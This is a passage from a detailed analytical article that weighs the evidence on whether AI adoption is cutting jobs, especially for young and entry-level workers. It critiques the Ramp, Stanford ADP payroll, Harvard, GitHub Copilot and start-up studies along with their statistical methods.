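| Low-intensity, entry-level | 3,969 | 100.0 | 396,900 | −1.7% | −6,690 |
| **Both groups, entry-level** | 5,633 | | 413,374 | | **−4,719** |

Across the two groups, the gains and losses in total headcount almost cancel out. Low-intensity adopters employ 17 times as many people as the heavy spenders, so their 0.6% fall offsets the heavy spenders' 10.2% gain. Entry-level headcount across both groups falls by about 1%.

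Neither total differs significantly from zero. Given the standard errors, the result for all staff could be anywhere from about 24,000 fewer jobs to 24,000 more, or 3% either way. For entry-level staff, the range is from about 18,500 fewer to 9,200 more. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the low-intensity group, where a small error in the percentage changes the total by thousands of jobs.

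The sum also assumes that an estimate for the average firm holds for large firms, which it may not. If one company with 50,000 employees cut a fifth of its staff, the low-intensity average could fall by less than 0.0001 log points, but the 10,000 lost jobs would be more than twice the total gain at the high-intensity firms. Roetzer uses this example and asks how many start-ups it would take to replace those jobs. The study's figures imply that a high-intensity adopter has about 2.7 more employees than it otherwise would, so it would take around 3,700 such firms, more than double the number in the sample. Roetzer's company is hypothetical, and the study has no separate estimate for firms of that size.

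When Fortune asked about the other adopters, Kharazian replied that outside the high-intensity group Ramp found no job gains but no broad job loss either. That is a fair summary and consistent with the calculation above. The first of the "key takeaways" in Ramp's letter is less consistent with it, because it gives 10.2% as the growth of "firms that adopt AI" before adding that high-intensity adopters account for all of it. The average over all 5,633 adopters, counting each firm once, is about 2.5%, and chance could explain a difference of that size. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford University's institute for economic policy research, repeats the looser wording, putting growth at 10% "among firms that adopted enterprise AI" and likewise adding that the highest spenders drove it.

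### Measuring AI use and staff

The intensity formula excludes later hiring from its denominator, but that hiring can still raise the numerator, which is AI spending in the first three months. Suppose two firms each start with 20 employees and spend $20 a month on AI per employee. One stays at 20 employees, and its intensity is $20. The other grows to 24, 27 and 30 employees over the three months and spends $480, $540 and $600. Its intensity is $1,620 ÷ (20 × 3), or $27. The growing firm ranks higher because it hired, even though both firms spend the same on AI per current employee.

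An undercount would have a similar effect. If a firm has 30 employees but Revelio's data show 20 in the month before adoption, its spending per employee will look 50% higher than it is, which could put the firm in the top third. If Revelio's count later rises to 30, the firm will appear to have grown by 50%. The comparison firms would not offset this error because they adopt later, and any undercount that helped put them in the top third would be in the month before their own adoption.

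Kharazian and colleagues do not discuss either problem, but their month-by-month estimates suggest that neither is large. Both should show up soon after adoption, and the gap is only 0.3% in the first month and 2% after three months. The two groups also differ widely in spending per employee, so errors of this kind would mostly misclassify firms near the dividing line. Ranking firms by their headcount a year before adoption would be an easy check.

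The headcounts come from online profiles. An undercount that stays the same over time has little effect on the result, since the method measures changes. But the result can be distorted if profiles become more complete at one group of firms than at the other. For example, as a start-up becomes better known, more of its junior staff may list it as their employer, which would look like entry-level growth. The paper supports Revelio's weighting by saying that the weighted figures closely track benchmark labour statistics, but the only benchmark it names is Revelio's own series of public labour statistics. Agreement with national totals would in any case be weak evidence of accuracy at a firm of 27 people, where two or three missing profiles equal the whole estimated effect.

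Firms can also drop out of the sample because the study sets minimums for staff and spending. A start-up that buys AI and then fails will soon drop out, as will one that replaces most of its staff with software and keeps four people. This makes adopters' results look better than they were. The comparison firms are also selected, because a firm must survive long enough to adopt AI before it can count as a later adopter. These two effects bias the result in opposite directions, and the paper does not measure either.

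The entry-level estimate is also sensitive to small numbers, because the researchers add one to each count before taking the logarithm. Going from zero juniors to one adds 0.693 on that scale, while going from nine to ten adds 0.095. Imagine ten firms, nine of which have ten juniors throughout while the last goes from none to one. The number of juniors rises from 90 to 91, or 1.1%, but the average on the logarithmic scale rises by 0.069, which converts to 7.2%. Some of the 12% could therefore come from small firms making their first junior hires, which would add fewer jobs than the percentage implies. Total headcount does not have this problem, because every firm in the analysis has at least five employees and the researchers use the ordinary logarithm. This is another reason not to make much of the difference between 12% and 10%.

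### The companies behind the study

Ramp, which Dunham describes as an "AI finance platform", handles its customers' payments to AI vendors, so it gets more business when they spend more on AI. Kharazian advises business owners who have tried AI without gains to "keep at it", because the benefits require a minimum level of spending and some time to learn. The advice may be sound, but it also suits his employer, and a disappointed customer would struggle to prove it wrong, since they could always have spent too little or stopped too soon. Revelio sells workforce data, so it also benefits from the publicity of a widely quoted study.

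Still, the paper does not read like an advertisement. It reports that most adopters saw no gain, which is awkward for anyone selling AI, and it prints the flagged months and the less flattering comparisons alongside the main results. The acknowledgements list ten outside readers who gave feedback, including the Stanford economist Nick Bloom and Martha Gimbel of the Budget Lab at Yale, but this does not mean that they agree with the conclusions.

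The researchers' discretion in choosing a definition of intensity is a bigger worry than dishonesty. They tried several definitions and published results for one. They give sensible reasons for the choice, but anyone who tries several definitions has several chances to find a striking result, and outsiders cannot check the alternatives without the two companies' data. Publishing the estimates for the other definitions would resolve this concern without revealing anything about individual customers.

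Roetzer also has a commercial interest, because his company sells AI training and he predicts that within three years people who are not "AI savvy" will have no job.

### "We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs"

The title of Kharazian's newsletter makes a general claim about AI and jobs, but the study only compares firms that bought AI sooner with firms that bought it later. It assumes that both groups would otherwise have grown similarly.

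The best evidence for the title is the flat result for low-intensity adopters, which employ most of the workers. Its 95% interval runs from a fall of 3.7% to a rise of 2.6%. If the assumption holds, buying a modest amount of AI did not lead the average firm to shed a tenth of its staff, let alone the 40% that Jack Dorsey cut at the payments company Block, citing AI. However, selection could be hiding a loss. If these firms, too, bought AI when they were about to expand, growth that was coming anyway might have offset the jobs that AI removed.

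Headcount is also a poor measure of whether anyone lost a job. A firm that dismisses ten support agents and hires twelve salespeople has grown by two. The study did not measure layoffs, although Kharazian and colleagues write that their main results show "no evidence that AI adoption is producing layoffs" and advise readers to be sceptical of chief executives who blame layoffs on AI. Kharazian told Fortune that the big technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and that some now blame AI for the correction. That may well be right, but the study does not test it.

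As Brynjolfsson pointed out in reply to the study, the design also does not show what happened to jobs at firms that never bought AI, some of which may have lost customers to firms that did. Smith, on his blog Noahpinion, limited his claim to individual companies but still read the result as cause and effect, writing that firms which adopt more AI "tend to hire humans rather than replacing them".

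The title of the version on Ramp's website, *Companies hire more after AI adoption*, comes closer to what the design can support, since "after" does not have to mean "because of". But the companies it refers to are fewer than a third of the adopters. The design could support a title saying that companies that spent heavily on AI early grew more than similar companies that started later.

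## Payroll records: the Stanford finding on young workers

Ramp's data show which firms pay for AI but not how old their employees are. The ADP payroll records that Brynjolfsson and colleagues use do give each employee's year of birth, along with occupation and pay, month by month. But ADP leaves out the employers' names, so the researchers cannot look up which firms adopted AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues include only full-time employees under 70. In the November 2025 version of their paper, the sample has 250,000 to 350,000 workers aged 22 to 25 each month, enough to follow one age group in one occupation. The government's Current Population Survey covers about 60,000 households a month but only 23 to 48 software developers of that age. With so few people, its estimates for a single occupation often swing by 20% or more from one month to the next.

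The panel is large but doesn't mirror the economy. Manufacturers, wholesalers and big firms are over-represented, and very few firms have fewer than ten employees. Because a firm must appear in every month since January 2021, the panel excludes companies that have started or failed since then. Its total employment grew by 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, about twice the 3.1% growth in national payrolls. ADP supports the Stanford lab financially and may review the paper to prevent the release of confidential information.

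To rank occupations, the economists use ADP's own classification, which assigns more than 7,000 job titles to official occupation codes, and attach the GPT-4 exposure scores, which other researchers had checked against human ratings. They then divide the occupations into fifths. The least exposed fifth includes cleaners, plumbers and home health aides. The middle fifth includes nurses, truck drivers and schoolteachers, and the most exposed fifth includes software developers, accountants, receptionists and customer service representatives. Chief executives are also in the most exposed fifth, because the score reflects the tasks AI could do and does not predict who will lose a job.

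### How 13% became 19%

When Brynjolfsson and colleagues published the 13% figure in August 2025, they had adjusted it for anything that affected a whole firm. Their regression has the form

log E[y(f, q, t)] = α(f, q) + β(f, t) + γ(q, t).

Here y is the number of young workers at firm f, in exposure group q, in month t. The term α accounts for each firm's usual mix of jobs, and β accounts for anything that raised or lowered its young employment across all groups that month. The term γ then measures the growth of each exposure group relative to the least exposed group since late 2022. Suppose a firm has 40 young cleaners and 40 young customer service agents. If it loses a big client and both numbers fall to 36, β accounts for the whole change and γ is zero. If the cleaners stay at 40 and only the agents fall to 36, γ is −0.105, a relative fall of 10%.

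The same method gave 16% with data to September 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe that version's estimate in the text as a decline of 15 log points, which converts to a 13.9% fall for the most exposed group relative to the least exposed (exp(−0.15) − 1). The headline 16% matches exp(0.15) − 1, which is how far the least exposed group had moved ahead of the most exposed. The first version's estimate of −11.7 log points converts to a fall of 11%. Both headline figures therefore slightly overstated the decline.

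In August 2026 the economists stopped using this kind of estimate as their headline result. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that the estimate became more sensitive to how they set up the analysis after they improved their data. ADP has no job title for about 30% of workers. The earlier versions of the paper left those workers out, but the new one fills in many of the missing occupations from the same person's records in other months. The economists also improved the matching between ADP's occupation codes and the exposure scores.

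These changes substantially altered the old measure's estimates. Under the August 2025 sample rules, with data to June 2026, the estimate for the most exposed fifth of occupations is −5.3 log points. If there were no real difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in four. The next most exposed fifth shows a clearer decline, of 12.8 log points. Looser sample rules, which admit more small firms, give −6.8 and −11.3, both statistically significant. The within-firm evidence still points to a decline, but it no longer supports the original headline finding for the most exposed occupations.

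The new headline, the kept-pace gap, needs no regression. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of young workers in the two most exposed fifths fell by about 11%, while employment of young workers in the other three fifths grew by about 10%. The gap is

1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.19.

For every 1,000 young people in exposed occupations in November 2022, there were 890 in June 2026. If their numbers had grown as fast as those in less exposed occupations, there would have been 1,100. The shortfall of 210 jobs, or 19% of 1,100, consists of 110 jobs that were lost and 100 that were never added.

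| Data through | Comparison | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Most and least exposed fifths, within firms | 13% |
| September 2025 | Most and least exposed fifths, within firms | 16% |
| July 2025, recalculated | Two most exposed fifths and the other three | 15% |
| June 2026 | Two most exposed fifths and the other three | 19% |

Measured the same way, the gap widened from 15% to 19% in eleven months. The 13% figure that people quoted in the September 2026 debate was out of date. The economists had replaced it with 16% ten months earlier, then changed the measure itself in August.

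They prefer the kept-pace gap because it "requires no modeling choices", but it still depends on choices about the data. Employment among young workers in the most exposed fifth is 8% below its November 2022 level if they leave out workers with missing job titles, as they used to, and 12% below if they fill in the missing titles.

The economists also became more careful about the cause. In November 2025 they called their results early, large-scale evidence "consistent with" AI hitting entry-level workers disproportionately. In the August 2026 abstract they present the results as descriptive indicators, not causal estimates. On whether AI is behind the pattern, they write in their summary, "We cannot yet answer that question definitively."

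### Who fell behind

Employment across the panel grew by about 6% from November 2022 to June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The economists therefore see no economy-wide displacement. Later monthly figures are similar. *Canaries Dashboard*, a July 2026 update by ADP's chief economist, Richardson, put employment in highly exposed occupations 0.1% above its level a year earlier, compared with 1.1% growth in the least exposed.

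Young workers make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large change in their employment barely changes the total. In November 2022, 57% of them worked in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI. Their employment in those occupations then fell 11%, which lowered overall young employment by about six percentage points. Growth in other occupations offset about four of those points, so the panel had 2% fewer young workers, while every older age group grew.

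To compare age groups, the economists calculate the percentage change in each occupation's employment, then compare the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth. They use a longer panel for this, made up of firms that ADP has followed since January 2018. For workers aged 22 to 25, the most exposed fifth did worse by 17.9 percentage points. For those aged 26 to 30 the difference is 4.8 points, and for older groups it ranges from 1.4 points worse to 3.1 points better. None of the differences above age 25 is statistically significant. If demand for exposed occupations had simply fallen, older workers should have lost ground too.

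Individual occupations show the same contrast. By September 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20% below its late-2022 peak, while older developers' employment kept growing. Among home health aides, whose work has little exposure to AI, employment has grown most in the youngest group, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* in October 2026. But Lichtenberg (2026), in *'It's not going away'*, reported from the same dashboard that employment of workers aged 31 to 34 also fell by 1.7% in the year to April 2026. In that year, employment of young workers fell by 3.8% in highly exposed occupations and grew by 2% in the least exposed.

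The gap comes from fewer hires, not more departures. The economists count a hire when someone appears on a firm's payroll who was not there the month before, and a separation when someone disappears from it. They add up each over twelve months and divide by headcount at the start. Since 2022, both rates have fallen in exposed and less exposed occupations alike. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in the most exposed fifth of occupations as in the least exposed fifth, whereas a wave of AI layoffs would have pushed separations up. A gap in hiring between the two groups opened after 2022.

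### Automation, pay and place

The study's best evidence that AI is involved comes from data on how people use it. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, publishes an index of how often conversations with Claude concern each occupation's tasks. It also classifies the conversations as automation, such as telling Claude to format a document, or augmentation, such as asking it to explain a concept or check one's own work. The Stanford economists call augmentation complementary use.

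The Stanford researchers put automation, complementary use and overall use into one regression. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment grew 9.8 percentage points less in occupations one standard deviation higher on automation. The gap was 3.6 points at ages 26 to 30 and a statistically insignificant 0.6 points at 50 and over. Complementary use had no significant association with employment of young workers and a small positive one with employment of workers over 40. Results were similar with newer releases of the index.

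A general slump in office work would not obviously produce that pattern. However, the index covers only one company's products, and Claude itself sorts the conversations. The usage data come from 2025 and 2026, so they cannot show that people were automating these tasks when hiring began to weaken.

Base pay has hardly diverged between occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. Among young new hires, the economists find no obvious link between exposure and pay, although weaker demand for young workers might be expected to lower starting salaries. They suggest that salaries adjust slowly, or that AI raises the value of some tasks while it replaces others. Their data exclude bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

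The economists cannot identify which firms use AI, so they grouped states by how much their workers use Claude. In the states with the heaviest use, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth fell by about 19%, and it fell least in the states with the lightest use. This is what one would expect if AI were responsible. But states differ in other ways, and the decline was also steepest in the West, where much of the technology industry is.

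### The decline before ChatGPT

The longer panel in the August 2026 revision shows that exposure meaningfully predicted young workers' employment before large language models came into wide use. During the pandemic, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. It peaked in mid-2020 and then began to fall, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. In the November 2025 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had written that exposure was not a meaningful predictor in the period before large language models.

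By November 2022 it had fallen back to roughly its 2018–2019 level. The economists argue that if the relative decline were only a pandemic boom fading, it should have stopped there. Instead it continued for another three and a half years and left exposed occupations about 17 points below the old level.

That is good evidence that the decline is not entirely a return to normal, but it doesn't show that anything changed when ChatGPT came out. The exposed group lost about 13 points in the roughly two and a half years from mid-2020 to November 2022, or a little over five points a year. It then lost about 17 points in just over three and a half years, or a little under five a year. On these rounded figures, the decline was no faster after ChatGPT's release than before it. A new cause, possibly AI, may have replaced an earlier one at about that time, but the averages alone don't show this.

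### Interest rates

Two economists at Google, which sells AI, have made the most detailed case for another cause. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue that the decline came too soon after ChatGPT's release for AI to have caused it. Almost half of the decline among software engineers and customer service staff had happened by June 2023. OpenAI first released a version of ChatGPT for companies that August. At the end of 2023, fewer than 10% of large American businesses told the Census Bureau that they planned to use AI in producing goods or services within six months.

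Iscenko and Curto Millet then looked at 238 million online job advertisements collected by the data company Lightcast. Using the same exposure scores as the Stanford study, they found that vacancies in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and dropped sharply over the rest of the year. The Federal Reserve had begun its fastest series of interest-rate rises in forty years that March, and ChatGPT's release was still more than six months away. The researchers consider information, finance and professional services especially sensitive to the cost of capital. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth are in those sectors, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth.

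Their explanation for why young workers suffered most is arithmetic. An occupation with 100 workers at every age from 22 to 65 would have 400 workers aged 22 to 25. If employers hired and dismissed nobody for a year, the 25-year-olds would turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds would arrive, leaving 300, a fall of 25%. The group aged 26 to 30 would still have 500, because the people who turned 26 would replace those who turned 31. A hiring freeze that treats all ages alike can therefore look as if employers are cutting young workers in particular.

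If AI were replacing junior staff in particular, advertisements for junior jobs should also have fallen more than those for senior ones. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that both fell roughly in parallel and that advertisements for junior jobs stabilised sooner.

The Stanford economists replied in February 2026 with *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used other researchers' estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to interest rates. On average, occupations more exposed to AI respond less to rates, since construction and similar work is very sensitive to borrowing costs and has little AI exposure. Young workers also lost ground in AI-exposed occupations whether or not those occupations were sensitive to rates. In the August revision, adjusting for rate sensitivity narrows the gap only from 17.9 points to 17.8.

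This test is weaker than those two numbers suggest. The rate estimates come from before 2020 and mainly reflect industries that produce goods, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge. They may miss what higher rates did to software companies in 2022, the case Iscenko and Curto Millet have in mind. They also don't distinguish young workers from old.

When the Stanford economists adjust for changes affecting whole firms, the decline among exposed young workers becomes notable only in 2024, and they accept that other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier fall. SIEPR's brief *What is really happening to jobs?* takes a similar view, that causes other than AI are plausible around 2022 and that AI is a more plausible cause by 2024, when the models were better and more firms used them. Brynjolfsson is a senior fellow at SIEPR but did not write the brief.

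The ageing argument has limits too. The economists found a similar divergence in occupations that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, where hiring rates differ less between exposed and less exposed jobs to begin with. They also found that between 2019 and 2025, young workers' share of new hires fell by about one percentage point more for each standard deviation increase in AI exposure. This can be reconciled with the parallel fall in junior and senior advertisements, because in a weak market a 28-year-old may take a job advertised as junior.

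Their remaining argument is that the gap kept growing long after interest rates had peaked. But a single lasting drop in hiring can widen the gap for years. Suppose an occupation hires 100 people aged 22 each year, and all of them stay until they turn 26. It has 400 young workers. If it then hires only 80 a year, the number falls to 380 after one year, 360 after two, 340 after three and 320 after four. The widening since 2022 therefore need not mean that the pressure on young workers was increasing.

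But hiring does have to stay low for those four years. A rise in interest rates explains that less well as rates come down, so AI or some other lasting change is more likely to explain the later part of the decline than its start.

### Remote work and education

The next table shows how the gap for workers aged 22 to 25 changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations that are alike in other respects. Each estimate is the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, so −0.179 means a gap of 17.9 percentage points.

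| Adjustment | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.179 | 0.036 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −0.178 | 0.041 |
| Whether the work can be done from home | −0.173 | 0.040 |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | −0.152 | 0.046 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −0.091 | 0.053 |
| Interest rates, remote advertisements and degrees together | −0.080 | 0.057 |

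Remote work is a plausible alternative explanation to AI because beginners may learn less when their colleagues are at home, which makes them less attractive to hire. The table suggests remote work explains little. Yet the economists Lambert and Schindler, using Revelio's online profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounts for most of the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied their method to payroll data, the link with AI remained while the link with remote work disappeared.

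They attribute this to the data. One difference is that Lambert and Schindler, like the Ramp study, use Revelio's seniority levels to decide who is junior, while the Stanford economists use age. The choice of definition may therefore affect both the size of an estimate and which cause appears to matter.

Of the economists' three adjustments, the one for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces the gap most, halving it to 9.1 points, which is significant only at the 10% level. With all three adjustments, the gap is 8.0 points and no longer statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for that estimate runs from a gap of about 19 points to an advantage of about 3 points for the exposed group, so it includes both the full original gap and no gap.

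Whether it is right to adjust for degrees depends on why employers might be hiring fewer recent graduates. Students missed a lot of teaching during the pandemic, and if that left recent graduates less well prepared, employers may be hiring fewer of them for reasons unrelated to AI. In that case the adjustment is right, and the unadjusted gap overstates AI's role. But AI may be best at the written, formal knowledge that colleges teach, in which case adjusting for degrees would remove part of the effect the economists are trying to measure. They treat the two estimates, 18 points and 9, as the ends of a range.

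The data can't easily settle the matter, because exposure and education overlap so much. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% of workers with degrees. In occupations where at least 70% of workers have degrees, employment of young workers has fallen generally, with little difference by exposure, which supports the education explanation. In occupations where at most 30% have degrees, employment of young workers fell in the most exposed occupations and grew in the least exposed. Poorly prepared graduates can hardly explain this divergence, which is visible up to age 30.

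The economists tried several other checks, which made little difference. They tested whether the collapse in technology hiring after the pandemic explained the gap. In the panel of firms that starts in 2021, the gap is 19.3 points unadjusted, 19.0 without computer occupations and 16.6 without technology firms. With five other measures of AI exposure, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth still falls by 10% to 13%.

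### A smaller gap in national data

The American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey, can be used to check whether the pattern extends beyond ADP's clients. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth grew by 2.2 percentage points less than in the least exposed fifth, with a 95% interval from 5.5 points less to 1.1 points more. The gap in the payroll data over the same period was 13.2 points. Restricting the survey to full-time employees, to match the payroll sample, hardly changes the survey gap.

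The gap in office work (professional services, information and finance) is similar in the two sources, at 21.3 points in the survey and 23.1 in the payroll data. These sectors employ 34% of the young workers in the ADP panel but 22% of those in the survey, which is one reason the overall payroll figure is larger. In education, health care and public administration, the most exposed young workers are ahead by 24.5 points in the survey but behind by 7.4 in the payroll data.

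Part of the disagreement may come from the survey. The Census Bureau revised its population estimates for 2024, mainly to count immigrants better, which changed the weight it gives to different respondents. It advises against comparing totals across the two years. Counting respondents without weights widens the survey's gap to 4.7 points, still far below 13.2. A Census Bureau working paper by Lee Tucker, based on government administrative records, finds a broadly similar pattern by age and industry, which supports the direction of the Stanford result but not its size.

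Brynjolfsson and colleagues advise against applying the size of their estimates to the whole economy. They particularly worry that some of the young people missing from the panel may have found similar work at firms outside it, most likely new or very small businesses. A panel of established companies would record those hires only as losses.

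## Other studies that follow firms after they adopt AI

Several other research teams have linked measures of firms' AI use to staffing records. Most have not found the growth in junior jobs that Kharazian and colleagues report at firms that spend heavily on AI. In the closest comparison, two Harvard economists used the same employment data as Ramp and found that junior employment fell.

### Firms that advertise for "GenAI integrators"

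Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, identify adopters from job advertisements. They searched almost 199 million American vacancies for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering" and found about 603,000 matches. They then used a language model to pick out the 131,845 that sought someone to bring generative AI into a firm's work, a role they call a GenAI integrator. A firm counts as an adopter if it has posted at least one such vacancy. In the May 2026 version of the paper, 10,433 of the 281,111 firms in the sample are adopters.

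The measure seems to track real use. After ChatGPT's release, the share of workers' own job descriptions that mention generative AI rose by 1.35 percentage points more at adopters than at other firms.

Until the end of 2022, junior employment moved in parallel at adopters and non-adopters. It then fell at adopters, and within six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to non-adopters. Senior employment kept growing faster at adopters, as it had for years. Juniors make up about 41% of adopters' staff, so a 9% fall in their number would reduce total employment by less than 4% if senior employment held steady.

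Hosseini and Lichtinger also compare juniors with seniors at the same firm, which controls for anything that affects the whole firm. The result is again about 9%. They also date each firm's adoption from its first integrator vacancy and apply Callaway and Sant'Anna's method, as Ramp's researchers do. They find that adopters do not differ significantly from other firms in the eight quarters before adoption. Junior employment starts to fall about two quarters after adoption and is down 8% after eight quarters.

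This last estimate is hard to reconcile with the first. The first comparison counts a firm as an adopter throughout, even if it posted its first integrator vacancy in 2025. About 400 firms a month were adopting in 2024, so roughly 4,000 of the 10,433 had not yet adopted by the middle of that year, when the 9% gap had already opened. If junior employment falls only after adoption, and takes two years to fall by 8%, the gap across the whole group should have been much smaller by then. The economists suggest that firms cut junior hiring early because they expected AI to take over the work later. If so, junior employment should also have fallen before the first integrator vacancy, but the estimates by adoption date show no such fall. Some of the 9% may therefore have another cause that affected these firms from early 2023.

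Higher interest rates might also explain the weakness in junior employment at adopters. Hosseini and Lichtinger checked whether adopters had cut staff more than other firms after unexpected rate rises between 2015 and 2021, and found no sign that they had. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because rates rose much faster in 2022 than at any time in that period. Their comparison of occupations is better evidence that AI played a part. Between late 2022 and early 2025, junior employment at adopters fell by about 7% in the occupations most exposed to AI relative to the least exposed, after allowing for the same difference at non-adopters. The equivalent figure for senior staff kept rising. A general slump at these firms would not obviously affect junior and senior staff so differently.

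Most of the decline comes from slower hiring. The economists estimate that adopters hired four fewer juniors a quarter than they otherwise would have, and describe this as a reduction of about 80% from an earlier average of 5.1. That average seems to cover all firms, most of them small non-adopters. Adopters hired about 30 people a quarter, roughly half of them juniors, so hiring four fewer is a reduction closer to 25% than to 80%.

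This estimate also measures changes in the number of people hired, not percentage changes, which is a problem when one group of firms is five times the size of the other. Suppose every firm cut junior hiring by a fifth. Adopters would go from 15 junior hires to 12 and non-adopters from about four to just over three, and the method would attribute a loss of about two hires a quarter to AI. The employment estimates avoid this problem because they use logarithms, which measure proportional changes.

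### Why the sign differs from Ramp's

The definition of junior cannot explain the disagreement, because both teams count the lowest two of Revelio's seven levels.

The difference in end dates is not a good explanation either. The Harvard data end in March 2025, eleven months before Ramp's, so growth that began after that would appear only in Ramp's figures. But Ramp's largest gains come from firms that had adopted AI by late 2023, which were at least 16 months past adoption by March 2025. At Ramp's high-intensity adopters, the gap in total headcount was already about 21% after 12 months.

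Hosseini and Lichtinger compare adopters with non-adopters, while Kharazian and colleagues compare them with later adopters. This difference looks like a more promising explanation, but the entry-level estimate for heavy spenders hardly changed when Ramp's researchers used firms that never adopted AI as the comparison group.

Firm size is a more plausible explanation. The average adopter in the Harvard study has 546 employees, compared with 27 for the average heavy spender in Ramp's data. Ramp's low-intensity adopters, which are larger, show no gain in junior staff. Kharazian's idea is that AI lets a small company expand into new lines of business. That applies less to a large company, which may recruit fewer trainees instead.

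The two teams also define adoption differently. Hosseini and Lichtinger identify adopters by their job adverts for AI integrators, so they would miss a start-up that gives all its programmers coding agents but never advertises for an integrator. A large insurer that does advertise for one may want to automate particular tasks. Identifying adopters by these adverts could select firms that want to save labour, while high spending per employee could select firms that want to grow.

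Hosseini and Lichtinger acknowledge that they miss "silent" adoption, and argue that this probably makes their estimate too small. That holds only if silent adopters also lose junior staff. If silent adopters add junior staff, as Ramp's heavy spenders do, junior employment in the comparison group rises and the estimated loss becomes too large. This error would probably be small, because heavy spenders are about one in thirteen firms in Ramp's sample, and a 12% gain at those firms raises the average by about one percentage point.

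Firm size and the way each study measures adoption are the most likely reasons the two studies' estimates have opposite signs, but the published results cannot separate these explanations because large firms also post more vacancies of every kind. Both teams use Revelio's data, so they could check how many of Ramp's 1,664 heavy spenders ever advertised for an integrator, and whether those firms gained or lost junior employees.

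### Copilot licences at large companies

Raymond and Dillon measured adoption directly, using GitHub's monthly licence data for 5,414 companies with an average of about 8,300 employees. They linked this data to Revelio's employment histories. In one preliminary analysis, they compared companies that eventually bought GitHub Copilot with companies that did not, before and after the release of ChatGPT. Relative to non-buyers, buyers' hiring of technical staff fell by 10.1%, while their technical headcount rose by 6.7%.

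So data on the same companies over the same period can be used to argue either that AI destroys jobs or that it creates them. Raymond and Dillon think neither figure measures the effect of Copilot. The buyers had recruited heavily in 2021, so their hiring had more room to drop, and most of those hires were still there. The same explanation could apply to Ramp's result, which is also a difference in headcount at firms that had been growing fast.

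To get around the problem, they use the dates of contract reviews. Every company in the sample already paid GitHub to store its code and had a regular review of that contract. Large companies find it easier to approve a new product at such a review, because the lawyers, security staff and buyers are already meeting. The dates were set before Copilot launched in January 2023, so they should be unrelated to a company's hiring plans. The researchers can then compare a company reviewed in February with one reviewed in November.

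A year after the review, companies were about 19 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than companies still waiting for review, and their monthly technical hiring was 7.6% lower. If Copilot caused the whole difference, the fall must have come from the companies that adopted it because of the review, and scaling the effect to those companies gives an estimated 29% drop in quarterly technical hiring. The 95% interval for that estimate runs from a fall of about 61% to a rise of about 9%, though the unscaled 7.6% difference is statistically significant.

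Junior software engineers account for much of the decline. Hiring of them fell by roughly 40% at the companies that adopted because of a review. Raymond and Dillon found no clear change for experienced software engineers. Hiring of accountants did not fall after a review, and reviews held before Copilot existed had no effect on technical hiring, so general budget cuts are an unlikely explanation. Dillon works at Microsoft, which owns GitHub and is unlikely to have wanted this result.

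The study detected no change in technical headcount. The average company has 823 technical workers and hires about 18 a month, so a 7.6% fall in hiring means 16 fewer hires over a year. That is 2% of the technical staff, which is too small for the study to distinguish from zero. Headcount can therefore look flat for a year or more while beginners find it much harder to get hired. A decline of this kind is compatible with the flat result for Ramp's low-intensity adopters but not with the 12% gain at heavy spenders.

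The evidence on Copilot is mixed. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a study by Baird and colleagues in which Copilot adoption was associated with more hiring of entry-level software engineers. Earlier growth at the adopting companies could also explain this association.

### Start-ups with more exposed work

The gains Ramp found are concentrated at small, fast-growing companies. Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) study similar companies in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, a National Bureau of Economic Research conference paper. Their sample covers 94,789 American start-ups founded between 2018 and 2021, with an average of 11 employees and about $3 million raised. Like Ramp's study, the paper uses employment data from Revelio.

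The researchers take a start-up's mix of occupations just before ChatGPT's release and calculate the share of its tasks that generative AI could do. They do not observe whether the start-up bought AI. They compare more exposed start-ups with less exposed ones before and after the release. Employment fell by 8% at fully exposed start-ups relative to those with no exposure. The fall came within two quarters and lasted until the end of the data in 2025.

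The 8% figure applies to a fully exposed start-up, and hardly any such companies exist. Average exposure is 31%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, so full exposure would be about seven standard deviations above the average. If the effect is proportional to exposure, a start-up at 41% would have lost about 0.8% more of its staff than one at 31%, which is less than a tenth of a person at a firm of 11. The 8% is not comparable with Ramp's 12%, which concerns actual purchases of AI.

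The job losses fell mainly on junior staff and on people who carry out work rather than manage it. They came mostly from departures, whereas the declines at larger firms came from slower hiring. About half of those who left took around six months longer to find another job, and many moved to lower-paid work. Start-ups whose founders could code cut the most staff, which fits an explanation based on AI, since those founders would find the tools easier to put to use.

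More exposed start-ups were also more likely to reach the top quarter of firms by sales and to raise venture capital. Ramp's researchers had no sales figures, so they could not check for this combination of higher sales and fewer staff.

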